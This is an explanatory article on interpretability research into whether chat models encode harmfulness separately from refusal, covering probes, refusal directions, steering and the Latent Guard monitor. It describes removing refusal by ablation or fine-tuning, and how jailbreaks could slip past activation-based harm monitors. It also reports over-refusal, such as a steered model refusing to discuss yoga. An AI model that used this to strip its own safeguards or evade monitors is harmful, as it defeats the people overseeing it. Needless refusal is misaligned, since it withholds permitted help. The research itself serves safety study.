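# Whether Language Models Recognize Harm Separately from Deciding to Refuse

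## How a model's internal states are read and changed

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then trains it further to hold a conversation and to refuse dangerous requests. When a model refuses to give someone bomb-making instructions, it seems to have both recognized that the request was harmful and declined it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, have been trying to find out whether these are two separate processes and, if so, how one leads to the other.

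Harm recognition is the model's internal detection that a request or text is harmful, regardless of how the model responds. A refusal is a reply that declines to help. The refusal gate is the internal step between them that turns what the model has detected into refusing or complying. Developers care how separate these are because a monitor could use harm recognition as a warning signal even when the model complies, and an attacker might be able to remove a separate refusal gate while leaving harm recognition intact.

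### Four cases, two of them informative

Every request falls into one of four cases, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the model refuses it.

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Asked how to make a bomb, it apologizes and declines | Asked how to make a bomb, it lists the steps |
| **Harmless request** | Asked how to kill a frozen computer program, it declines | Asked how to bake a cake, it gives a recipe |

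Developers want models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Answering a harmful request is a safety failure, and refusing a harmless one is an over-refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) describes over-refusal as declining safe instructions that resemble harmful ones.

Testing whether a model recognizes harm separately from deciding to refuse requires prompts on which it fails, either harmful requests that it answers or harmless ones that it refuses. If a model refuses all of 100 harmful requests and answers all of 100 harmless ones, the labels "harmful" and "refused" apply to the same 100 prompts. A classifier trained to detect harm from the model's internal states is then identical to one trained to detect upcoming refusal, and its accuracy can't show which of the two it detects. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*,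 Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore collected harmful and harmless prompts, both refused and answered. They checked whether the model's internal states on the failures were closer to its states on prompts of the same harmfulness or on prompts that received the same kind of reply.

Such prompts can be hard to find. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, gave eight small chat models 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions and sampled 20 replies to each. With no safety instructions in the prompt, OpenChat 3.5 complied with 67% of the harmful questions and refused none of the harmless ones. Llama 2 Chat complied with none of the harmful questions and refused 4% of the harmless ones. Each of these two models therefore lacked one of the four combinations of question type (harmful or harmless) and response (compliance or refusal).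 Vicuna produced all four, complying with 21% of the harmful questions but refusing only 1% of the harmless ones.

The case a prompt falls into also depends on how the experimenter defines refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Zheng and colleagues did much the same for harmless questions. On harmful questions, they found that a model sometimes opened with a refusal and then complied, so they used a separate safety classifier and counted any safe reply as a refusal. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), another language model reads ten replies to each prompt and marks whether the assistant states that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked. Under that rule, a reply that opens with "I can't help with that" and then gives the requested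 instructions counts as a refusal, whereas Zheng and colleagues would have counted it as compliance.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, typically 32 in a model with seven billion parameters. Each layer reads the list for a token and adds something to it. In the notation of Arditi and colleagues, slightly simplified, a layer does this to the list *x* for the token at position *i*:

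*x̃ᵢ* = *xᵢ* + Attention(*x₁*, …, *xᵢ*)

new *xᵢ* = *x̃ᵢ* + MLP(*x̃ᵢ*)

The attention step brings in information from the current token and earlier ones, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) step works on the current token alone. Each step only adds to a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. An activation is the value of this stream at one layer for one token. In many models of this size, an activation has 4,096 numbers, so it can be thought of as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

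Attention looks only backwards. An activation can therefore carry information about everything before its token and nothing after it, which makes position important. Chat models add a further wrinkle, because the developer wraps each request in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's begins. Two positions matter most for harm and refusal:

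- The **last instruction token** is the final token of the user's own request, and the earliest point at which the model has the whole request in view.
- The **post-instruction token** is the final token of the template, just before the reply. The model computes the first word of its answer from the activation here.

The template tokens are identical for every request, so if activations at the post-instruction token differ between a request about bombs and a request about cake, attention must have carried that difference there from the request.

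Researchers can also compare versions of a model to help determine when a signal formed. A base model has only been pretrained on general text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant and teaches it to refuse. A signal already present in the base model therefore cannot be a product of refusal training. Most developers release only some versions, but the research institute Ai2 publishes checkpoints of its OLMo-3 model from throughout training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, used 25 of them to follow how the model's representation of moral content forms.

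### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. To build one for harm, an experimenter runs a few hundred prompts through the model, records the activation *h* at one layer and one token for each, labels the prompts harmful or harmless, and fits a score such as

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *w* is a list of weights as long as the activation and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and summing. The experimenter then checks the scores on prompts that played no part in the fitting. The language model itself stays as it was.

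Some studies report a probe's accuracy, and others report its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC measures only ranking, a probe with an AUC of 1 can still misclassify many prompts if its cut-off is too high or too low.

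Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, points out that the probe is trained separately from the model, so a high score shows that information about a property is present in the activations but not that the model uses it. The evidence he reviews on whether models use such information is mixed. One team used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a model's activations, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects, which suggests that it was using the information the probe had found. Another team removed properties such as part of speech from the activations and found that removing a property that was very easy to probe could make little difference to the model's word predictions.

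A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model. Belinkov describes a control in which the experimenter shuffles the labels and trains the probe again. If the probe still scores well, it is powerful enough to memorize the labels, and its score on the real ones is weaker evidence about the model. Simple linear probes tend to memorize less than complex ones, which is one reason work on harm and refusal mostly uses them. The control does not help when the harmful and harmless prompts differ in some other consistent way, such as length or phrasing, because a linear probe can pick up that difference too.

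### Directions and the angle between them

An even simpler tool than a trained classifier is subtraction. Take a set of prompts D⁺ that have some property and a set D⁻ that lack it, average the activations in each set at the same layer and token, and subtract:

*v* = (average of *h* over D⁺) − (average of *h* over D⁻)

The result, called the difference of means, is a direction in activation space that points, for example, from the average for harmless prompts towards the average for harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues keep its length, which is the distance between the two averages. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rescales the direction to length one.

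The harmfulness direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, taken at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the one, taken at the post-instruction token, that best controls whether the model refuses. Reblitz-Richardson computes it as the average activation on refused requests minus the average on answered ones. Chua and colleagues, following the earlier work, instead compute both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and change only the token at which they read the activations. Since their two directions come from the same subtraction, only tests on the informative cases or on the model's behavior can show whether the names "harmfulness" and "refusal" fit.

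Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. They compute it by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, adding the results, and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite.

A made-up model with only two numbers per activation shows how this works. Suppose that harmful requests average (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). The harm contrast is (2, 0). Suppose also that the refusal contrast comes out as (0.2, 2). Then:

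- The sum of products is 2 × 0.2 + 0 × 2 = 0.4.
- The lengths are 2 and √(0.04 + 4), which is about 2.01.
- The cosine is 0.4 / (2 × 2.01), or about 0.1, an angle of roughly 84 degrees.

The harmfulness and refusal directions are close to perpendicular, and a prompt's internal state can lie far along one but barely along the other. If the experimenter had used only harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered, and had read both contrasts at the same token, then subtracting harmless from harmful and answered from refused would have compared the same two groups and given the same vector. The cosine between the two directions would have been exactly 1, regardless of how the model represented harm and refusal.

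In slides on their study, Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions of Llama 2. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. Their cosine has a typical size of one over the square root of the number of dimensions, which for 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore low, but about six times what chance would give.

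This formula probably underestimates how much unrelated directions overlap, because real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson puts the average overlap of evenly random directions at 0.012. For random directions that match the spread of the model's real activations, the 95th percentile is 0.070, and a cosine of 0.1 is only modestly higher. At the template token where the model commits to a reply, activations vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, and the 95th percentile there was 0.41 in a comparison of two decision directions. These baselines come from one model and may not apply to Llama 2, but a cosine is hard to interpret without a baseline. Reports of a cosine should also name the layer, because Chua and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12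 and become less similar towards the end of the network.

### Steering

Steering is the intervention that probes lack. The experimenter adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is running and watches what the model then writes:

*x′* = *x* + *αv*

Here *α* sets the strength of the push. In the two-number model, adding the harm contrast to a harmless request at (1, 0.5) moves it to (3, 0.5), which raises its harm coordinate to the average for harmful requests. Adding the refusal contrast instead moves it to (1.2, 2.5). If the language model then refuses, it does so even though the harm coordinate has moved only a tenth of the way from harmless to harmful.

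Researchers can also remove a direction from a model's activations, which Arditi and colleagues call directional ablation. They scale the direction to length one, giving *r̂*, and subtract from each activation its component along *r̂*.

*x′* = *x* − *r̂*(*r̂* · *x*)

Ablating the refusal contrast moves a harmful request from (3, 2) to about (2.77, −0.28). The second number drops below zero, but the first changes little because the cosine between the two contrasts is only 0.1. If the cosine were near 1, the ablation would have removed nearly all of the harm reading too.

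If pushing along a direction changes behavior in a specific way, the later layers must respond to that direction, which a probe cannot establish. But a hard enough push in almost any direction will garble a model's output, so Arditi and colleagues chose among their candidate vectors partly by how little each one otherwise disturbed the model. Steering may also produce an activation that the model would never produce by itself. Nor does steering reveal what a direction means, since the axes in a real model, unlike those in the toy one, are not labeled. A push that makes a model refuse could be acting on the refusal gate directly, or it could be making the model represent the request as harmful, which then triggers the gate as usual.

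### The clusters of 2024

The current line of work grew out of studies in 2024 which found that harmful and harmless prompts form separate clusters inside chat models. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write pairs of harmful and harmless questions that share a verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They matched the two sets for length, with averages of 14.0 and 13.8 tokens. They then plotted the top-layer activations at the last token of the whole input along the two directions of greatest variation. In all eight models, the harmful and harmless questions largely fell on different sides of a line.

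The researchers wanted to explain why safety prompts work, meaning the instructions to behave responsibly that developers put before a user's request. The prompts might help models recognize harm, or models might already recognize harm but fail to refuse until a prompt makes refusal more likely. The plots supported the second explanation. Adding a safety prompt shifted both harmful and harmless questions towards the region where models refuse, without noticeably widening the gap between them. With Llama 2's official safety prompt, OpenChat 3.5's rate of complying with harmful questions fell from 67% to 12%, while Llama 2 Chat's rate of refusing harmless questions rose from 4% to 21%.

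In the same paper, Zheng and colleagues also ran an experiment that gives stronger evidence than the plots because it involves an intervention. They turned the safety prompt into a set of adjustable numbers and trained it. Training it to keep harmful and harmless questions distinguishable in the activations, with no pressure towards refusal, did little to make the models refuse. Average compliance on a separate set of malicious questions was 7.8%, against 9.8% for the hand-written prompt they had started from. When they instead trained the prompt to move harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it, with no separate harm objective, compliance fell to 1.8%.

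Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained classifiers to tell malicious prompts from normal ones using the internal states at each layer of a model. They tested models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% within a few more. Results were about the same for base models as for chat models. Base models have had no refusal training, so the difference the classifiers found in them is unlikely to be a decision to refuse. It is less clear that the classifiers detected harm, because the malicious prompts came from existing test sets and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so the two groups may well have differed in style.

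In the same year, Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction controls refusal in 13 chat models. According to Zhao and colleagues, it then became common to measure how harmful a request was by how similar its activation was to the refusal direction. Zheng and colleagues, however, had fitted separate boundaries for harmfulness and refusal, and Arditi and colleagues themselves cautioned that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger". They had computed it by subtracting activations on harmless prompts from activations on harmful ones, at the template tokens after the request. The models refused nearly every harmful prompt and answered nearly every harmless one, so these prompts could not distinguish a direction that represents harm from one that controls refusal.

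## The evidence for a separate harmfulness direction

Zhao and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) argue that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that the two are easiest to read at different tokens. Their evidence comes from comparing activations on prompts that models handle correctly and incorrectly, and from steering three chat models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. The steering experiments include a test in which the model should answer "Certainly" about a harmful request and "No" about a harmless one.

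### Two tokens with the same request in view

Earlier studies had usually read activations at the post-instruction token, which comes at the end of the template tokens that follow the request. Zhao and colleagues found that when they deleted only these template tokens, chat models refused far fewer harmful instructions, even though in Llama 2 the tokens are just a short marker that closes the user's turn.

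One explanation is that refusal often forms at the template tokens, after the model has processed the request. But deleting those tokens also removes the format the model was trained on, so it may behave less like an assistant and more like a program that continues text. The observation is consistent with both explanations, but it gave the researchers a reason to compare the last instruction token with the post-instruction token. The model has access to the whole request at both tokens, so any difference in what their activations represent must come from what the model computes at each.

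### Which group the failures resemble

For this comparison the researchers used only plain requests, with no tricks for getting around refusal. The harmful requests that the model refused formed one reference group, and the harmless requests that it answered formed another. The failures were the remaining prompts, and for each one the researchers measured which group its activation was closer to, layer by layer. The comparison amounts to a score:

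*s* = cos(*h*, *μ*₁) − cos(*h*, *μ*₂)

Here *h* is the activation of the failed prompt, *μ*₁ is the center of the refused harmful group, *μ*₂ is the center of the answered harmless group, and cos is cosine similarity. A positive score means that the prompt looks more like a refused harmful request. The sign to expect depends on what the activations at that token represent:

| Failed prompt | If activations track harm | If activations track refusal |
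|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model answered | Positive | Negative |
| Harmless request that the model refused | Negative | Positive |

Zhao and colleagues found that the model's representations grouped requests by harmfulness at the last instruction token. Harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the harmful requests it refused, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the harmless requests it answered. At the post-instruction token, the representations instead grouped requests by whether the model refused them, so the harmful requests it answered lay closer to the answered harmless group, and the harmless requests it refused lay closer to the refused harmful group.

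As a made-up example, suppose a model answers a harmful request. At the last instruction token, its activation might have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the center of the refused harmful group and 0.6 with the center of the answered harmless group, for a score of +0.2. At the post-instruction token, the similarities might be 0.5 and 0.7, for a score of −0.2. The activation starts closer to the refused harmful group and ends closer to the answered harmless group, although the few template tokens in between contain nothing about the request.

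The researchers repeated the comparison at every template token after the request and at the three tokens before the template, averaging over the middle layers. The last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of failure fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in every model. Picking the best of several tokens can make a result look stronger than it is, but there was an independent reason to expect this one, because it is the earliest point at which the model has the whole request. A harm monitor could therefore fail if it read the activations even one token late.

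Zhao and colleagues pointed out that these patterns don't prove that the post-instruction token represents refusal. The activations there might still track harmfulness, with the model misjudging some requests. A model that misclassified a bomb request as harmless would answer it, and a model that misclassified a question about killing a computer program as dangerous would refuse it. Both errors would produce the clusters that the researchers saw. The errors would have to arise after the end of the request, because the same prompts fell on the correct side at the last instruction token. It seems odd for a model to start misjudging harm at that point, but the clusters alone can't rule it out. They also can't rule out that such readings track the wording of requests rather than harm.

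### Two scores for each prompt

To see how much harmfulness and refusal differ on individual prompts, Zhao and colleagues scored each prompt at both tokens. The model's "belief of harmfulness" is high when the activation at the last instruction token lies closer to the refused harmful requests than to the other reference group. Its "belief of refusal" is high when the same is true at the post-instruction token. "Belief" here refers only to this relative closeness.

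The researchers found that the two scores did not always rise and fall together, as they would if both measured one property. A model could refuse a harmless request that had a low harm score, or answer a harmful request that had a high one.

They also scored jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some add a string of odd text to the end of the request, some use persuasion, and some place the request inside a ready-made template. Overall, these prompts had negative refusal scores, so at the post-instruction token they looked like requests that the model answers. Some still had high harm scores, which suggests that the model registered the harm and complied anyway. A jailbreak that also lowers the harm score would get past a monitor that relies on that score.

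### Steering harmless requests towards harm

Clusters, like probes, can't show whether the model uses the information, so Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to the activations of harmless requests. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 then refused requests they would normally answer. Adding the refusal direction also made them refuse.

The overlap between the two directions is probably too small to explain why a push along either one causes refusal. With the cosine of about 0.1 that the researchers report for Llama 2, a push of length 10 along the harmfulness direction moves the activation by only 1 along the refusal direction. If the overlap explained the whole effect, a push of length 1 along the refusal direction would be just as effective. It seems more likely that later layers turn the harm signal into refusal, as a refusal gate would. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and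 colleagues (2026) strengthened harm recognition on ambiguous prompts. More than 93% of the resulting harmful interpretations ended in refusal in Qwen2.5 and Mistral but only 9.5% in Llama 3.1, so the two signals can be distinct and still connected.

However, refusal rates can't show whether the harmfulness direction represents harm, which then leads the model to refuse, or is just a second direction that produces the wording of a refusal.

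### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues designed the reply inversion task to separate these two possibilities. In ordinary use, a model answers a harmful request with refusing words such as "Sorry" and a harmless one with agreeing words. The task reverses this pattern by asking the model about the request instead of asking it to carry the request out.

Take a request for help making a cake. The researchers rewrite it as a statement that the user wants to make a cake, then add the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. They run this prompt under three conditions:

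1. Without steering, the model answers "No", which is correct.
2. With the harmfulness direction added, the model answers "Certainly".
3. With the refusal direction added, the model still answers "No".

Either direction would make the model refuse when the user asks for a cake recipe, but the two lead to opposite answers when the user asks whether the cake could cause harm. The harmfulness direction makes the model answer "Certainly" to that question. Models often use that word to begin complying, so a direction that merely produced refusing words should not have produced it. Both the refusal and the "Certainly" are how the model would normally respond to a harmful request. This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction changes what the model registers about the request and doesn't just favor particular words.

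### What a "No" can show

The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. A reader of the researchers' forum post about the study asked whether "refusal rate" in this task meant the share of "No" answers. If it did, the reader argued, steering had not produced a real refusal, because a model that replies "No" has answered the question instead of declining to answer it.

Zhao and colleagues confirmed that they had counted "No" answers. They replied that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes the effect of steering with it, which is to make the model produce words with a refusing sense, and that the context determines which words. They suspected that models learn during fine-tuning to refuse by using such words. They left open whether models also represent the more general idea of declining to answer.

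The reader then asked what would happen if the prompt did not tell the model to choose between "Certainly" and "No". The researchers expected the model to sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still answer with something like "No".

The same task with a harmful request makes the difficulty clearer. Zhao and colleagues also worked through a request to make a bomb, this time subtracting the harmfulness direction:

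| Request | No steering | Steering on harmfulness | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

Steering along the harmfulness direction changes the answer in both cases, as we would expect if the model registered a different level of harm. Adding the refusal direction produces "No" in both cases, overriding the correct answer in the bomb case. With that direction added, the answer no longer reliably shows what the model has registered.

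This weakens the claim that steering on refusal leaves harm recognition unchanged. The "No" about the cake could mean that the model still registers the request as harmless. It could also mean that steering raised the harm signal but pushed the answer even more strongly towards "No". The result does show that the refusal and harmfulness directions are distinct, since steering towards harmfulness should have produced "Certainly" for the cake and left "Certainly" in place for the bomb. A cleaner test would use answers that don't suggest agreement or refusal, such as the letters A and B. If steering on refusal left harm recognition unchanged, the model would keep giving the correct letter for both requests.

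### How much the low cosine shows

The low cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is weaker evidence that they are separate because researchers read them at different tokens. A model may represent the same property differently at different tokens, so two directions for harm could have a low cosine even if the model had no separate representation of refusal.

Measurements by Chua and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Besides the two directions from the prompt, they computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from the first 32 tokens of the model's reply. In Qwen2.5 7B, the cosines were:

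| Directions compared | Layer 12 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness in the prompt and harmfulness in the reply | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Refusal in the prompt and refusal in the reply | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Harmfulness and refusal, both in the reply | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Across most layers of the same model, the harmfulness and refusal directions read from the prompt had a cosine between 0.05 and 0.17. The cosines between directions for the same property read at different positions were not much higher. When the researchers read both directions from the reply, the two were much more similar to each other than either was to the direction for the same property in the prompt. In this model, the position where a direction is read seems to affect the angle at least as much as the property does.

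The researchers changed both the position and the examples they subtracted, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of position. For the reply, they computed refusal as the average activation on refused replies minus the average on harmful ones, which they obtained by removing the refusal direction. At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness directions from the prompt and the reply remained aligned, as did the two refusal directions, while harmfulness and refusal were close to perpendicular. The prompt's harmfulness and refusal directions were also clearly separate in Gemma 2 but more entangled in Mistral.

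Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found a similar effect without trying to measure two different properties. He compared two ways of reading harm from the same layer of four small chat models. One used the activation at the last token of the template. The other used the largest value in each activation dimension across the tokens of the request. The resulting directions were about 73 degrees apart on average (a cosine of about 0.29). Each direction still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, even on activations read the other way.

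Llorente-Saguer then removed the direction he had found at the last template token and trained a new harm classifier on what remained. The AUC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 when he read the activations at that token, but changed by no more than 0.02 when he read them across the request. He concludes that his measurements can't determine whether these readings come from one underlying representation or separate ones. He also notes that finding the mechanism a model actually uses would take steering experiments like those of Zhao and colleagues, or a way of breaking activations down into the model's own features.

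The clusters of failed prompts are less vulnerable to the position objection. If the model only re-encoded the same information between the two tokens, as if it had rotated every activation into new coordinates, the cosine between the two directions could fall to almost zero. But a rotation preserves the angles among the activations at a given token, so a harmful request that was closer to the refused harmful group before the rotation would still be closer to it afterwards. The failed prompts switched which group they were closer to between the tokens, so the way the model represents them relative to the other prompts must have changed.

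The evidence from the reply inversion task doesn't depend on the cosine either. If the two directions encoded the same property at different tokens, both should push the model towards the same answer about the cake, but they pushed it towards opposite answers.

Measuring both properties at the same token would give a more informative cosine. For harm, a researcher could subtract the average for answered harmless requests from the average for answered harmful ones. For refusal, they could subtract the same answered harmless average from the average for refused harmless requests. Each subtraction would change one property and hold the other fixed. This method needs enough answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones, but well-trained models make few of either mistake.

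### Differences between kinds of harm

The harmfulness direction is an average over many kinds of dangerous request. Zhao and colleagues found that it may vary by risk category, whereas refusal directions are more consistent across categories. The model may therefore represent the harm in a request for help with fraud differently from the harm in a request for a weapon, but produce much the same refusal signal for both.

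If a model represents different kinds of harm along different directions, a single averaged direction can still detect each kind, but with a weaker signal than a direction made for it. Suppose there are four kinds, with perpendicular directions of equal length. Their average has a cosine of 1/√4, or 0.5, with each of them. A fraud request that moves the activation by 10 along the fraud direction moves it by only 5 along the average. With nine such kinds, the shift along the average would be only a third of the shift along the fraud direction.

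The difference in consistency is some further evidence that the harmfulness direction isn't simply a refusal signal, which would presumably be as uniform as refusal itself. It doesn't establish that the direction represents harm itself, because a direction that partly reflected the topic of a request would also vary between categories.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the finding might help explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model to behave badly in one area makes it behave badly in others. If fine-tuning acts mainly on a refusal signal that all categories share, then teaching a model to accept one kind of dangerous request could weaken its refusals of other kinds. They leave this hypothesis for future work.

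### What remains when refusal is gone

Fine-tuning an open model on examples of compliance with harmful requests can make it stop refusing. Zhao and colleagues found that this fine-tuning had little effect on the harm signal. The model answered requests it had previously refused, but its activations at the end of those requests still clustered with those for harmful requests.

Fine-tuning is a stronger test than removing a single direction, because it can change any weights the trainer selects. It isn't the strongest possible test, because training a model to answer harmful requests rewards it for changing its replies, not for ceasing to recognize harm. The model may even need much of the information it uses to recognize harm in order to give a relevant answer.

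It is unclear whether the refusal signal survives fine-tuning. In the published abstract, Zhao and colleagues report minimal impact only for the harm signal, but on the project page they report it for both harmfulness and refusal. If the refusal signal also survives, activations at the post-instruction token would still resemble those for a refused request, even though the model now complies. The fine-tuning would then have acted at some later step, and activations at that token would not always show what the model is about to do.

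Llorente-Saguer obtained a similar result with a different method of removing refusal. He studied "abliterated" models, which are chat models with the refusal direction removed from their weights by the procedure of Arditi and colleagues. He trained harm classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, after stripping the final punctuation, which would otherwise have distinguished the two sets. In four model families, the AUC for each abliterated model was within 0.003 of the AUC for the original chat model. A harm direction fitted on the chat model also worked about as well on the abliterated version, although the best direction had shifted by 11 to 42 degrees.

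It is less surprising that harm detection survives here than in the fine-tuning experiment. Abliteration targets one direction, and Llorente-Saguer read harm mostly from the tokens of the request, where that direction accounts for little of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. His main experiments also used small models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, but they extend the finding to more model families than Zhao and colleagues tested. Later replications in OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS add to the evidence for separate signals.

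### Latent Guard

A harm signal that persists when a model fails to refuse could work as a safety check. Zhao and colleagues built such a check, Latent Guard, which classifies each request by whether its activation falls in the cluster of harmful or harmless requests. The developer can cut off the reply to a request classified as harmful, while the model should answer one classified as harmless even if it would otherwise have refused. The method can therefore address both jailbreaks and over-refusal, and it uses activations the model computes anyway.

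Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a model that Meta fine-tuned to classify unsafe content. They tested both on jailbreaks that had succeeded, on plain harmful requests that the chat model had answered, and on harmless requests that it had refused. The largest reported gap was on persuasion prompts with Qwen2, where Latent Guard identified 75% as harmful and Llama Guard 3 identified 17.8%. Latent Guard also did well on the refused harmless requests, and the researchers describe its overall performance as comparable to or better than that of Llama Guard 3.

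These prompts were a demanding test for the chat model, because it had already failed on all of them. They don't show how the two guards compare on ordinary traffic, where most requests are harmless and even a low rate of false alarms would block many users. Llorente-Saguer tested both on 670 harmful prompts and 750 harmless ones, including 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. He measured how many harmful prompts each guard caught when its cut-off allowed false alarms on only 1% of the harmless prompts:

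| Detector | AUC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |

At that cut-off, Llama Guard 3 would catch about 624 of the 670 harmful prompts and Latent Guard about 386. Their AUCs differ by only 0.035, so a detector with a high AUC can still miss many harmful prompts when false alarms have to be rare.

The two comparisons are compatible because Llorente-Saguer used plainly written requests, while many of Zhao and colleagues' requests were disguised. Llama Guard 3 was clearly better at detecting harm in plain requests. Latent Guard did better on persuasive rewrites that had already gotten past the chat model, and Llorente-Saguer's test included none of these.

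## What the refusal direction stands for

In the reply inversion task, adding the refusal direction made models answer "No" whether the request was harmful or not, so the direction does not simply represent harm. Establishing what it does represent is harder. In several studies, researchers have examined whether the single direction that Arditi and colleagues found in June 2024 underlies every kind of refusal, and what else in the model influences it.

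### One direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at every template token after the request. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, so this produced 160 candidate directions. They then tested the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

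Adding that direction at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B would normally list three health benefits of yoga when asked, but with the direction added, it declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. It also refused to list verbs in the present continuous, which it called illegal and unethical. Removing the direction made models that had refused nearly all harmful requests largely stop refusing them.

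### Harm, declining or a stock opening

The direction could stand for harm or for refusal, and these prompts can't separate the two. It could also stand for the opening words of the refusals, which were stock phrases such as "I cannot".

The model gave danger as its reason for refusing the yoga request, which seems to be evidence that the refusal direction stands for harm. But that reason may come from the reply's opening words and not from any change in how the model represents yoga. Once a model has written that it is unable to help, a warning about harm is probably the most familiar way to continue.

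The way the researchers chose the direction makes the stock opening a serious candidate. Instead of generating full replies, they scored each candidate by how likely the model was to begin with a refusal word. If *P* is the total probability of the tokens with which a model usually begins its refusals, the score is

score = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*))

The score is 0 when *P* is 50% and rises with *P*. For Llama 3, the set of refusal tokens contains only "I", as in "I cannot". With the chosen direction added, the average score on harmless instructions was 7.7 in Llama 3 8B, or a probability above 99.9%. In Llama 3 70B it was only 0.1, or about 53%. A direction that only made the model start with "I" would also have scored well.

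The researchers excluded directions from the last fifth of the layers because a direction there might be little more than the model's code for a particular word. They also removed the refusal direction from Llama 3 8B and asked the model to repeat a standard refusal sentence, which it did. The model can therefore still produce those words without the direction, though the direction could still be what normally leads it to begin a response with them.

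Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested this idea on a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines a factual question it can't answer. In Qwen3 1.7B, he could make wrong answers open with a refusal phrase by pushing the activations along any of three directions. Only about a third of those replies became actual refusals, and the share was about the same when he forced the opening phrase and left the activations alone. So the push seems to have controlled little beyond the opening. Gemma 2 2B completed 87% of its refusals after a very strong push but only 30 to 40% after a weaker one. Both models are small and neither experiment involved harmful requests, so safety refusals could work differently.

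Apology is too narrow a description of refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that about half of the models it covered apologized little or not at all. Ninety percent of refusals were explicit, making it clear that the model would not comply.

Two further results conflict on whether the refusal direction is closer to harm or to declining. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) broke each activation down into a few features from a large learned dictionary. The features linked to refusal were more similar to the refusal direction than those linked to harm, although their cosine with it was only 0.23. But Maskey and colleagues found that over-refused prompts overlapped with answered ones along the refusal direction. If the direction stood for declining, the over-refused prompts should have been grouped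 with the refused ones, as Zhao and colleagues found at the post-instruction token. Where over-refused prompts fall may depend on the model, the layer or the kind of over-refusal.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

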